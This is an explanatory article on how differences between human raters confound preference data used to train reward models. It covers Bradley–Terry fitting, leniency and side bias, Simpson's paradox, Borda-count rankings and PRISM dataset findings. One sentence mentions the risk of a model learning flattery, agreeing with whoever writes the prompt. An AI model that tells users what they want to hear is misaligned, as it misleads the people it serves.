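# Confounding from annotator-specific factors in human preference data

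## Preference data and what it means for a rater to confound them

Human preference data are records of which AI-written answers people like better. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses, then picks one. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these choices and use them to adjust how a model behaves, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose are called raters. Some work for a data vendor, and others are chatbot users who get two answers instead of one.

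Raters differ in their knowledge, background, alertness and instructions. These differences can confound preference data when they are correlated with differences in the prompts and responses the raters see. A feature of a response, such as its length, can then look popular or unpopular because of who judged it. In the textbook medical example of confounding, doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, so the patients who take it may die more often than the rest even though the drug helps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, formally described confounding in preference data and wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier work in the field had addressed confounding by user-specific factors.

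### From a choice to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest RLHF procedure in four steps. Raters rank a language model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, perhaps by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to favor responses with higher scores. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices. These methods use the same labels, so any problems with the labels affect them too.

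Raters see different interfaces. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows one of the earliest, which Anthropic used in the research that led to its Claude models. The rater holds a conversation with the model and chooses between two candidate answers. ChatGPT has shown pairs of answers to its ordinary users, and Arena, a public site for comparing models, does the same and adds a button for ties. In all of these, the person who judges the answers has usually written the prompt too. Lambert lists it as an open question whether one person should do both jobs, though the concern there is flattery, where a model learns to agree with whoever is asking. Splitting the jobs is harder in practice because a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time.

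A preference label records which of two responses the rater chose, while a rating scores a single response, for example from 1 to 5. Developers mostly train on choices and keep ratings as extra information. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. One early scale had eight points, an even number to prevent ties, but the developers reduced the answer to a binary label before training. A rater who found one response far better and a rater who barely preferred it therefore produced the same label. The label is also purely relative, so it doesn't show whether either response is correct.

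The standard way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for the two responses, and $L$ for the label, with $L=1$ if the rater chose $y$ and $L=0$ if the rater chose $y'$. The model assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that

$$P(L=1) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

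If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the gap, and therefore these probabilities, unchanged, so preference labels can't determine the absolute level of a reward.

Nobody observes $r$. The developer substitutes a neural network $r_\theta$ and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

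$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{w}) - r_\theta(x,y^{\ell})\big),$$

where $y^{w}$ is the response that won, $y^{\ell}$ the one that lost, and the sum runs over all pairs in the data. A pair in which the winner already scores 2 points higher adds 0.13 to the loss. If the loser scores 2 points higher, the pair adds 2.13, so training pushes hard against that kind of mistake. Now take many pairs that differ in the same way, say a detailed answer against a plain one, and suppose the detailed answer wins a share $p$ of them. The loss is lowest when the gap in scores equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In other words, the fitted scores reproduce the win rate in the data, whatever produced that win rate, and neither formula has a term for who was judging.

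### Where human labels remain in 2026

Human comparisons used to be close to the centre of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) starts its history with OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used a single pipeline of human demonstrations, then a reward model trained on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. By 2025 the main part of post-training had become reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In 2026 many developers train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

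Other substitutes now do part of the raters' job. A language model can do the ranking, and in Anthropic's constitutional AI it does so by applying principles written beforehand by people. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry reward model for images and text without any human labels, for instance by treating a caption from the web as the winner and an altered version of it as the loser. Commercial demand has also shifted from labels to tasks, simulated environments and automatic checkers, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on data vendors.

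Human labels are still used, though. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it still engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data in its public summary of Gemini's training content, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes the same statement.

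The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA's open Nemotron family, was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. Its sources included HelpSteer2, a human-labelled set of about 10,000 items, and HelpSteer3, a set of 40,000 in which each pair carries a score from –3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is). Later models in the family replaced the plain Bradley–Terry scorer with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before it scores them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that such models generalise better. They still learn by matching recorded preferences. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* was trained on HelpSteer3, a subset of Arena's human votes and some synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopts the same mixture. If the human preferences depend on which rater judged which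 pair, a generative reward model would learn that dependence just as a Bradley–Terry scorer would.

Outsiders cannot tell how much confounding by raters matters for the leading closed models. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems is unknown, as Lambert notes, and as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Without a record of who judged which prompts, outsiders cannot check for confounding by raters.

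### Confounders, effect modifiers and random error

A confounder affects both a rater's exposure (the prompts, the responses and the differences between responses that the rater sees) and the rater's preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical expertise. Experts tend to ask about niche topics, and those questions draw complex answers full of jargon, which experts also tend to like.

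An effect modifier changes how strongly people like a feature, whether or not the modifier is related to exposure. If prompts are assigned at random to the same experts and lay people, both groups judge the same mix, but experts still favour the jargon more. This is a real difference in taste. The average over the two groups is correct for that pool of raters, but it can still be a poor guide to any one person's preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a language model tuned to average preferences may give worse answers to some subgroups, so they want estimates for each subgroup as well as for the whole.

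Random error is the part of a choice that has no system to it: a rater hits the wrong button, or two answers are so close that the same rater would pick the other one tomorrow. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's notation the label is a function of the difference in rewards and a noise term $U$ that is independent of everything else. Suppose that one click in ten goes to the wrong answer. A true win rate of 80% then shows up as 74%, and a true 40% shows up as 42%. Both move toward 50%, so noise makes preferences look weaker than they are. But if a feature is equally popular on two kinds of prompt, it remains equally popular after the slips, because they hit both kinds alike. More labels also average the scatter away. They do nothing against confounding, where a larger dataset only gives a more precise version of the wrong answer. (Carelessness that is worse among the raters who see certain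 prompts is no longer random error in this sense. It is a rater factor like any other.)

These definitions imply that a rater factor confounds only if it affects both exposure and preference. A rater's time zone may determine which batch of prompts they see, but it is not a confounder if it has no effect on preference. Expertise does affect preference, so whether it confounds depends on how prompts were assigned to experts. If exposure is random, expertise is only an effect modifier, which is why random assignment is the standard remedy.

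Raters can see systematically different material even when they don't write their own prompts. For example, a vendor may send medical questions to doctors. Timing can also matter. Lambert describes a typical contract in which data arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and developers want the responses to come from a recent version of their model. If the developer updates the model between batches, raters who quit after two weeks will have judged different responses from those who joined later.

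How much effect modification should matter to a developer depends on the target population, the people whose preferences the labels are meant to describe. Coyne distinguishes several roles that raters can play. They may stand in for the designers, as OpenAI's researchers said of the raters for InstructGPT, and then disagreement among them is just noise around the designers' view. Or they may supply evidence of what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own as its representatives, and then their disagreement is part of what the developer set out to learn. Confounding is a defect in all of these cases. Even a developer who cares only about the designers' standards does not want those standards to appear to change with the topic merely because different people wrote the prompts for each topic.

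### When an observed preference has a causal reading

A reward model is meant to predict which response people would choose if they were given a particular prompt and two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state this problem in the notation of clinical trials, with the prompt and two responses $(X,Y,Y')$ as the treatment and the label $L$ as the outcome. Every rater has a potential outcome $L(x;y,y')$ for every possible prompt and pair of responses, which is the choice that rater would make on seeing them. The data contain only the choice for the combination the rater did see. Three conditions together are enough to infer potential outcomes from the observed choices.

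Consistency means that the recorded label is the choice the rater would make when faced with exactly that prompt and that pair:

$$L = L(X;Y,Y').$$

It would fail if, for instance, the screen cut off half of one response, since the rater would then have judged a different text from the one in the record.

Unconfoundedness means that what raters would choose is statistically unrelated to what they see:

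$$L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \quad \text{for all } x,y,y'.$$

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this condition concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. Their main example of a violation is raters writing their own prompts.

Overlap, also called positivity, means that every combination has some chance of turning up:

$$0 < P(X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y') < 1.$$

Under these conditions

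$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y'],$$

so that the win rate in the data equals the win rate one would get by showing that prompt and pair to everybody. The proof takes two moves. By unconfoundedness, the raters who saw the pair would on average choose as all raters would, so restricting attention to them changes nothing. By consistency, what they would choose is what they did choose. Overlap guarantees that there are such raters to look at.

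If a rater variable $C$, such as expertise, affects both exposure and preference, the second condition fails for the pool as a whole. It may still hold among raters who share the same value of $C$. The conditional versions are

$$L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \mid C=c, \qquad 0 < P(X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y' \mid C=c) < 1,$$

and they yield a separate causal win rate, $\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y') \mid C=c]$, for each kind of rater. The price is that overlap becomes more demanding, because every kind of rater now needs some chance of seeing every kind of prompt and response. Somebody also has to have recorded $C$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concede that their own experiments assume known objectives for each user, which real data seldom provide.

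Requiring overlap in the text itself is unrealistic, because there are too many possible sentences and often at most one person scores a given pair. We can instead require overlap in features, such as the prompt's topic and type of task, and the response's length, style and correctness. This works only if the chosen features include everything that influences the reward, which is a strong assumption.

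Even an imperfect correlation between two factors in the training data can make a reward model less accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on artificial labels that depended on two features of a response, truthfulness and instruction following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. They then tested the models on pairs in which the usual relation was reversed. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the features had been uncorrelated in training to 57.8% when the correlation had been 0.9, while accuracy on test pairs that resembled the training data changed little (69.3% against 67.6%). The test did not involve differences between raters, but the same difficulty arises when a kind of rater and a kind of prompt nearly always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from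 several settings may allow weaker ones.

### Experts and lay raters, with numbers

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Each rater writes prompts and, for each one, chooses between a detailed answer and a plain one. Experts pick the detailed answer 80% of the time and lay raters 40% of the time, whatever the prompt. Experts write 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the everyday ones.

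| | Technical prompts | Everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer wins among experts | 80% | 80% |
| Detailed answer wins among lay raters | 40% | 40% |
| Share of prompts from experts | 90% | 10% |
| Detailed answer wins in the pooled data | 76% | 44% |

The last row is a weighted average of the first two: $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 40 = 76$ for technical prompts and $0.1 \times 80 + 0.9 \times 40 = 44$ for everyday ones. In the pooled data, the type of prompt appears to shift the win rate of detailed responses by 32 points, even though it has no effect within either group. If the two types of prompt are equally common, half of all prompts come from experts, so showing both types to everyone would give a win rate of 60% on each.

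Overlap holds here, but only thinly, since lay raters write just one in ten of the technical prompts. Anyone who knows which raters are experts can analyze the two groups separately and find no difference between prompt types within either group. If experts had written all the technical prompts and none of the everyday ones, the pooled figures would have been 80% and 40%, and no calculation on those data could determine whether the prompts or the raters caused the difference.

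A reward model fitted in the usual way receives the text but no information about the rater. By the formula for the best-fitting gap, it would score the detailed answer about 1.15 higher on technical prompts and about 0.24 lower on everyday ones. It would have learned that technical questions call for detail and everyday questions for brevity. Neither group follows this rule, since experts favour detail by 1.39 on both kinds of prompt and lay raters disfavour it by 0.41 on both. The rule is false but plausible, so a developer who inspected the reward model would have little reason to be suspicious.

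Ordinary testing would not expose the false rule either. On fresh data from the same pool, with equal numbers of each type of prompt, the false rule predicts the winner 66% of the time. A reward model that used the correct overall win rate of 60% for both types would always pick the detailed answer and be right only 60% of the time. The confounded model scores higher on held-out data because the topic of a prompt is a good clue to who is asking.

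This rule can be useful when a chatbot has no information about who is typing. Treating a technical question as an expert's is then reasonable, and usually correct for the population that supplied the labels. But the rule fails for people who do not fit the pattern. A patient who asks about a drug interaction gets the specialist's answer, though lay raters choose the plainer one 60% of the time. An expert with an everyday question gets the short answer, though experts choose the detailed one 80% of the time. These people account for only a tenth of the prompts of each type in the training data, but their share can grow after release. If lay people wrote more than three quarters of the technical prompts, the plain answer would win most comparisons on those prompts, but the reward model would still score the detailed one 1.15 higher.

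## How differences between raters bias ratings and comparisons

The experts and lay raters in the last example differed only in how much they liked detail. Raters also differ in how generously they score and in which side of the screen they favour. Generosity can badly distort ratings. When one person compares two responses, generosity affects both equally and doesn't change which one they prefer, but taste and side bias still do.

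### Leniency, taste and side bias

Let $x_j$ measure a feature of response $j$: its length, say, or simply 1 if it contains jargon and 0 if it doesn't. A simple model of the score that rater $i$ gives this response is

$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_i x_j + e_{ij}.$$

The rater intercept $a_i$ is the rater's leniency, the average score this person gives to responses without the feature. The rater slope $b_i$ is the number of points the feature adds to or subtracts from this person's score. The error $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score.

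Researchers often include the intercepts in this kind of model but leave out the slopes. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how people label hateful and offensive texts, gives each rater a separate baseline but assumes that a given feature affects every rater's labels equally. *PRISM-X* (2026) does the same for 0–100 ratings of AI responses. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) includes both intercepts and slopes, and treats a judge's severity as unrelated to the features that the judge rewards.

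For comparisons the natural quantity is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater picks the response on the left. In the Bradley–Terry model this equals the gap between the two scores. With differences between raters it becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c_i + b_i\,(x_{\text{left}} - x_{\text{right}}).$$

The slope is now in log-odds instead of points, and $c_i$ is the rater's side bias. In a footnote, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar allow for raters who systematically give the response on the left a higher value than the one on the right. A side bias of 0.4 means the left response wins 60% of the time when the two are equally good. If the answer with jargon appears on the left in 80% of pairs, it wins $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40 = 56\%$ of them, even if nobody cares about jargon.

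### A reversal in ratings

Suppose every rater scores a response 5 points lower if it has a certain feature. A lenient rater gives 80 to responses without the feature and 75 to responses with it. A strict rater gives 50 and 45. Each scores 100 responses, but the share of responses with the feature differs between the two raters.

| | With the feature | Without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 90 responses, mean 75 | 10 responses, mean 80 |
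| Strict rater | 10 responses, mean 45 | 90 responses, mean 50 |
| Pooled mean | 72 | 53 |

In the pooled data the feature seems to add 19 points, although both raters penalise it, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The lenient rater supplies 90% of the scores for responses with the feature and only 10% for responses without it, so the 30-point gap in leniency adds $0.8 \times 30 = 24$ points to the true effect of –5. If each rater had scored 50 responses of each kind, the pooled means would have been 60 with the feature and 65 without it, and the difference would have been correct.

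With this lopsided assignment, any gap in leniency above 6.25 points reverses the sign, so the gap can be much smaller than 30 points. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) had 100 participants rate about 17 AI-written case descriptions each. Differences in the raters' baseline strictness made up about 8% of the variance left after accounting for how each text was produced. On a 100-point scale where the remaining scores have a standard deviation of 20, that share would give the raters' baselines a standard deviation of 5.7. Two raters one standard deviation above and below the average would then differ by 11 points, which is more than the 6.25 needed to reverse the sign.

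Raters can also differ very little in leniency. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) estimated a variance of only 0.0014 between the baselines of raters who scored AI-written code against a predefined rubric. Even when raters do differ in leniency, a balanced design makes this mostly irrelevant to the comparison of interest. Each participant in *PRISM-X* rated four models in each of four domains, so a generous participant raised the scores of all four models alike.

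### What a comparison removes

When one rater judges both responses, the difference between the two scores is

$$(a_i + b_i x_{\text{left}}) - (a_i + b_i x_{\text{right}}) = b_i\,(x_{\text{left}} - x_{\text{right}}),$$

and the intercept is gone. The idea is old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wrote about a person who looks at two specimens of handwriting in an unusually generous mood and so sees a little more merit in both. In 1978 Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, gave this mood its own term in the equations and showed that it cancels. The design of the task removes it before any analysis starts, so the analyst needs no assumption about how lenient the raters are or how much they vary.

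British exam researchers have relied on this property for years. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes studies in which judges compare exam scripts from different boards. The first advantage it lists for the method is that it doesn't matter how good the judges think the scripts are in absolute terms. In the example above, the lenient and strict raters both score the response with the feature 5 points below the other response. If a point is worth 0.1 in log-odds, each rater chooses the response with the feature 38% of the time, so the pooled win rate is also 38%, however many pairs each rater judged.

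Anything else that adds the same amount to both scores also cancels. For example, a rater who enjoys medical questions may give every answer to them a few extra points, which has no effect on the choice between two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same observation about features of the prompt but think that these features rarely just add the same amount to both scores. The ideal conciseness, for instance, differs between a summary and a short story. Similarly, a rater may want more detail on medical questions than on others, and that preference does not cancel.

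Comparisons work even when raters use the scale in very different ways. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers two reviewers who each score a different item, on scales that may be miscalibrated in any way, and asks whether anyone could pick the better item more often than by random guessing. This difficulty disappears if one person judges both items, because any consistent scale gives a higher score to the item that person prefers.

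Comparisons cancel out a rater's leniency only when the same person judges both responses. If a developer builds preference pairs from different people's ratings, differences in leniency can bias the labels again. Suppose two raters both dislike a feature, but the lenient one gives 75 to a response with it and the strict one gives 50 to a response without it. The resulting label favors the response with the feature.

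Andrich noted, however, that a person's particular liking for one object affects every comparison that includes it. Andrich thought such likings less likely for items in a psychological test, but they are hard to rule out for AI responses. This weakens another advantage Bramley claims for comparisons, that "data can be missing in a non-random way without affecting the results". The claim holds if all judges share one scale of quality, but if their slopes differ, the results depend on which judge saw which pairs.

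### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about raters' errors

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists assumptions about raters that lead to the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that every response to a prompt has one fixed true score, and that a rater perceives this score plus a personal error and always picks the response that looks better. For every pair, the difference between the rater's two errors is an independent draw from the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. This holds, for example, if each error comes independently from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for everyone. If the errors were normal instead, the result would be Thurstone's model, which gives very similar probabilities.

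All disagreement between raters is then noise, with an average of zero and the same spread on every pair. This no longer holds when raters have different slopes. If $\bar b$ is the average slope, rater $i$'s error on a pair contains the term $(b_i - \bar b)(x_{\text{left}} - x_{\text{right}})$, which grows with the difference between the responses and recurs in every pair that this rater judges. If people who like the feature judge more of certain pairs, the result is confounding, because the errors on those pairs no longer average to zero.

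The assumption that raters' errors are equally spread also matters, because if one rater's errors are twice as spread out as another's, that rater's log-odds are half as large for the same difference in true scores. A small slope can therefore mean that the rater has a weak preference or that their judgments are inconsistent.

### Why a few prolific raters can set the result

Arena can estimate a separate score for each model because each model appears in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so an average model took part in over 26,000. A reward model has to learn from features that many responses share, since a given response typically appears in a single comparison. In the simplest version, where scores are a linear function of features, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. This regression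 estimates one slope per feature, even if the slopes differ between raters.

A linear approximation shows which slope comes out. Let $d_{ik}$ be the feature difference, left minus right, in rater $i$'s $k$-th comparison, and let $L_{ik}$ be 1 if the left response wins and 0 if it loses. For modest log-odds $z$ the probability of a win is about $\frac12 + \frac z4$. Without side bias, the rescaled label $m_{ik} = 4(L_{ik} - \frac12)$ therefore has an expected value of about $b_i d_{ik}$. Fitting one line through zero by least squares gives

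$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k d_{ik}\, m_{ik}}{\sum_i \sum_k d_{ik}^2} \approx \frac{\sum_i b_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i}, \qquad E_i = \sum_k d_{ik}^2.$$

The pooled slope is a weighted mean of the raters' slopes. The weight $E_i$ measures the rater's exposure to the feature as a sum of squared differences. Now divide the top and the bottom by the number of raters. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

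$$\hat b \approx \bar b + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_i, E_i)}{\bar E}.$$

The second term is the bias relative to a plain average over raters. It vanishes if exposure has nothing to do with taste. (Side bias would add $\sum_i c_i D_i / \sum_i E_i$, where $D_i$ is the plain sum of rater $i$'s differences. This is zero if each rater sees the feature equally often and equally strongly on both sides.)

Take ten raters. Nine of them like longer answers, with a slope of 0.5, and each judges 100 pairs in which the lengths differ by one unit. The tenth dislikes longer answers, with a slope of –0.5, and judges 525 pairs in which the lengths differ by two units. The exposures are 100 for each of the nine and $525 \times 4 = 2{,}100$ for the tenth. The plain mean of the slopes is 0.4, but the pooled slope is

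$$\frac{9 \times 0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 2{,}100}{3{,}000} = -0.2.$$

One rater has turned a liking shared by nine out of ten raters into a dislike in the overall result. That rater gave 37% of the labels but carries 70% of the weight, because squaring gives large differences more weight. Counting labels per rater would therefore have understated that rater's influence.

Whether –0.2 is wrong depends on the target population. It is clearly wrong if the ten people should count equally. Someone who wants to describe the average chatbot session rather than the average user might accept extra weight for heavy users, but hardly for raters who happened to be shown more extreme pairs. Assigning pairs at random would address the extreme pairs but not the raters' different workloads. Even when workload is not systematically related to taste, unequal workloads make the pooled slope depend heavily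 on which raters are in the pool. With the exposures above, it varies as much from one pool to the next as a simple average over two people.

The same weighting applies separately to each kind of prompt, and it causes the false rule in the experts example. The log-odds of choosing the detailed answer were 1.39 for experts and –0.41 for lay raters. On technical prompts, weighting these by 90% and 10% respectively gives 1.21, compared with the exact figure of 1.15.

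### Averaging that random assignment does not undo

The small discrepancy between 1.21 and 1.15 comes from the curve of the logistic function, and it would remain if every rater saw exactly the same pairs. Suppose half the raters have log-odds of 3 in favour of a response and the other half have log-odds of 1, for an average of 2. Their win rates are 95.3% and 73.1%, which average to 84.2%, but the log-odds of 84.2% are only about 1.67. The first group's win rate is already close to 100%, so their stronger preference hardly raises the average win rate.

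Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation for the gap. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\bar z$ the mean of the raters' log-odds and $V$ their variance, the pooled win rate is roughly

$$\sigma(\bar z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar z)\,V.$$

Here $\bar z = 2$ and $V = 1$, which gives $88.1\% - 4.0\% = 84.1\%$, very close to the actual win rate of 84.2%. That win rate correctly describes the pool, but its log-odds of 1.67 are lower than the raters' average of 2. The two can even have opposite signs. If 30% of raters have log-odds of 4 and 70% have –1, the mean is +0.5 but the response wins only 48% of its comparisons.

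Shirali and colleagues prove that one set of Bradley–Terry scores also cannot describe such a pool. In the half-and-half pool above, with slopes of 3 and 1, one extra unit of the feature produces pooled log-odds of 1.67. Bradley–Terry log-odds add up, so two units should produce 3.34, but they produce only 2.74.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, illustrate the consequences with two simulated coffee drinkers, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. Each pair of cups has random temperatures and is judged by a randomly chosen rater. A model that treats the labels as one person's learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys. In a similar experiment with text, one simulated rater favoured short sentences and the other favoured long ones. A language model tuned on their mixed labels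 produced medium-length sentences much more often than models tuned on either rater's labels alone. When all the labels came from a single simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences, the tuned model produced both. Dumoulin and colleagues call the rater's identity a confounding factor, but because raters were assigned at random, it is an effect modifier in the sense used here.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

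When one set of scores cannot fit the data, a reward model's fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory, provided that all pairs are equally common and data are unlimited. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating a response drawn at random from the whole set, with a comparison with itself counted as one half. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the label but that the reward model does not receive, which includes the rater's identity and could include the day of the week.

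This happens because minimizing the loss, without any penalty on large scores, makes each response's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. A response with more wins therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which responses it beat or how strong the raters' preferences were.

Their proof of a related result includes a case with three responses. Stated for 100 raters who always pick the response they value more, it looks like this:

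| | 60 raters | 30 raters | 10 raters | Mean value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Response C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats B and C by 60 to 40 each and has by far the highest mean value. Yet B gets the top score, because it beats C by 90 to 10. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known defect of Borda voting, which can fail to select an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

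The result depends on how often C is sampled, even though only 10 of the 100 raters rank it first. If C made up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, with A and B equally common, A would rank first overall. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. So the ranking depends on the mix of responses even if every rater sees the same mix, and no amount of extra data removes this dependence.

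Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's 60 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.53, which leaves A first.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count and the lowest average reward, but they win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either rival, so a reward model would hardly separate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count and average reward give the same order when the hidden context adds noise that is independent from one response to the next and has the same well-behaved distribution for all of them. Systematic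 tastes for a feature don't meet this condition, because they raise or lower all responses with the feature together.

The mean isn't obviously the better target. Shirali and colleagues favor it, arguing that comparisons determine each user type's scores only up to an added constant, and that essentially only weighted sums of the types' scores give an order that doesn't depend on those constants. Weighting each person equally then gives the average. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a rule that responds to strength of feeling can let the people with the most extreme preferences decide the outcome.

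When raters are randomly assigned to responses, differences in leniency shift all responses' ratings by the same amount on average, and least squares fitted to the ratings converges to each response's average score. That average is useful only if a 10-point difference means the same for every rater, which is not guaranteed when their scales are miscalibrated.

Anonymous comparisons cannot establish which response raters value more on average. Suppose every rater values response A at 0, while half value response B at 3 and half value it at –1. B is better on average by 1 point. If the two values of B were instead 1 and –3, B would be worse on average by 1 point. In both cases half the raters choose B and half choose A, so the labels are identical.

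## Self-written prompts and task instructions

Two common ways of collecting preference data link what raters prefer to what they see. Many projects ask raters to judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so a rater's interests and beliefs affect which prompts and answers they see. Others give a group of raters an instruction that changes both the prompts they write and the standard they use to choose between answers.

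### What people ask about

PRISM is a public dataset that links each conversation with an AI model to a profile of the person who held it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries and recorded their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first answered a survey about their background and the behaviour they wanted from AI. They then aimed to hold six conversations: two about anything at all, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial in their community. Within those limits they wrote whatever they liked.

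Up to four models, chosen at random, answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The models were instructed to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. From the second turn on, only the top-rated model answered, and the participant rated two of its answers each turn. In these later turns, the participant's taste therefore affected the responses as well as the prompts.

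Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts by meaning, and about 70% fell into 22 topics. For each topic, they used a linear regression to predict whether a conversation belonged to it from the participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, controlling for the type of conversation. They found that 11% of the identity coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. People from the US asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

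Identity would confound the ratings only if it also affected preferences, and a significant coefficient can still be small. People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. In 84% of the small neighbourhoods of similar prompts that Kirk and colleagues examined, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as varied as random sampling would produce. One neighbourhood, around the question "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Overlap is therefore good for many of PRISM's prompts, so an analyst can compare groups on the same question. People who asked the same question still gave different ratings, which suggests that their tastes differed, although they did not all see the same answers.

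### Topic and taste in model rankings

The rankings of the 21 models varied with the subject of the conversation and with the participants. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Relative to the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa.

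Kirk and colleagues warn that differences of this kind are confounded, because groups ask about different topics and models are better at some topics than others. In their example, men might ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 might be weak on that topic. Suppose everybody gives a model 60 points for its answers about aliens and 70 for everything else. If aliens make up 20% of men's prompts and 5% of women's, the model averages 68 among men and 69.5 among women. An analyst who ignored the topics would conclude that men like the model less, although men and women have identical tastes. A gap of 1.5 points could change the ranking of models of similar quality.

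To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues based the rankings on opening prompts from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. This balances the types but not the topics within them. They also repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and found that the top ten models had fairly similar shares of the collective preference. A shift of seven places within one region could therefore be partly due to sampling noise, as well as to topics and tastes.

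Kirk and colleagues also simulated a few people choosing a model for everyone. Each simulated group of 10 to 100 participants picked the model its members had rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how the wider US or UK sample had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model with lower average ratings. When only US men chose, the rest of the US sample tended to get a model it liked less. Since the men had rated answers to their own prompts, this result may reflect the subjects they raised as well as their tastes. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice in an opening turn.

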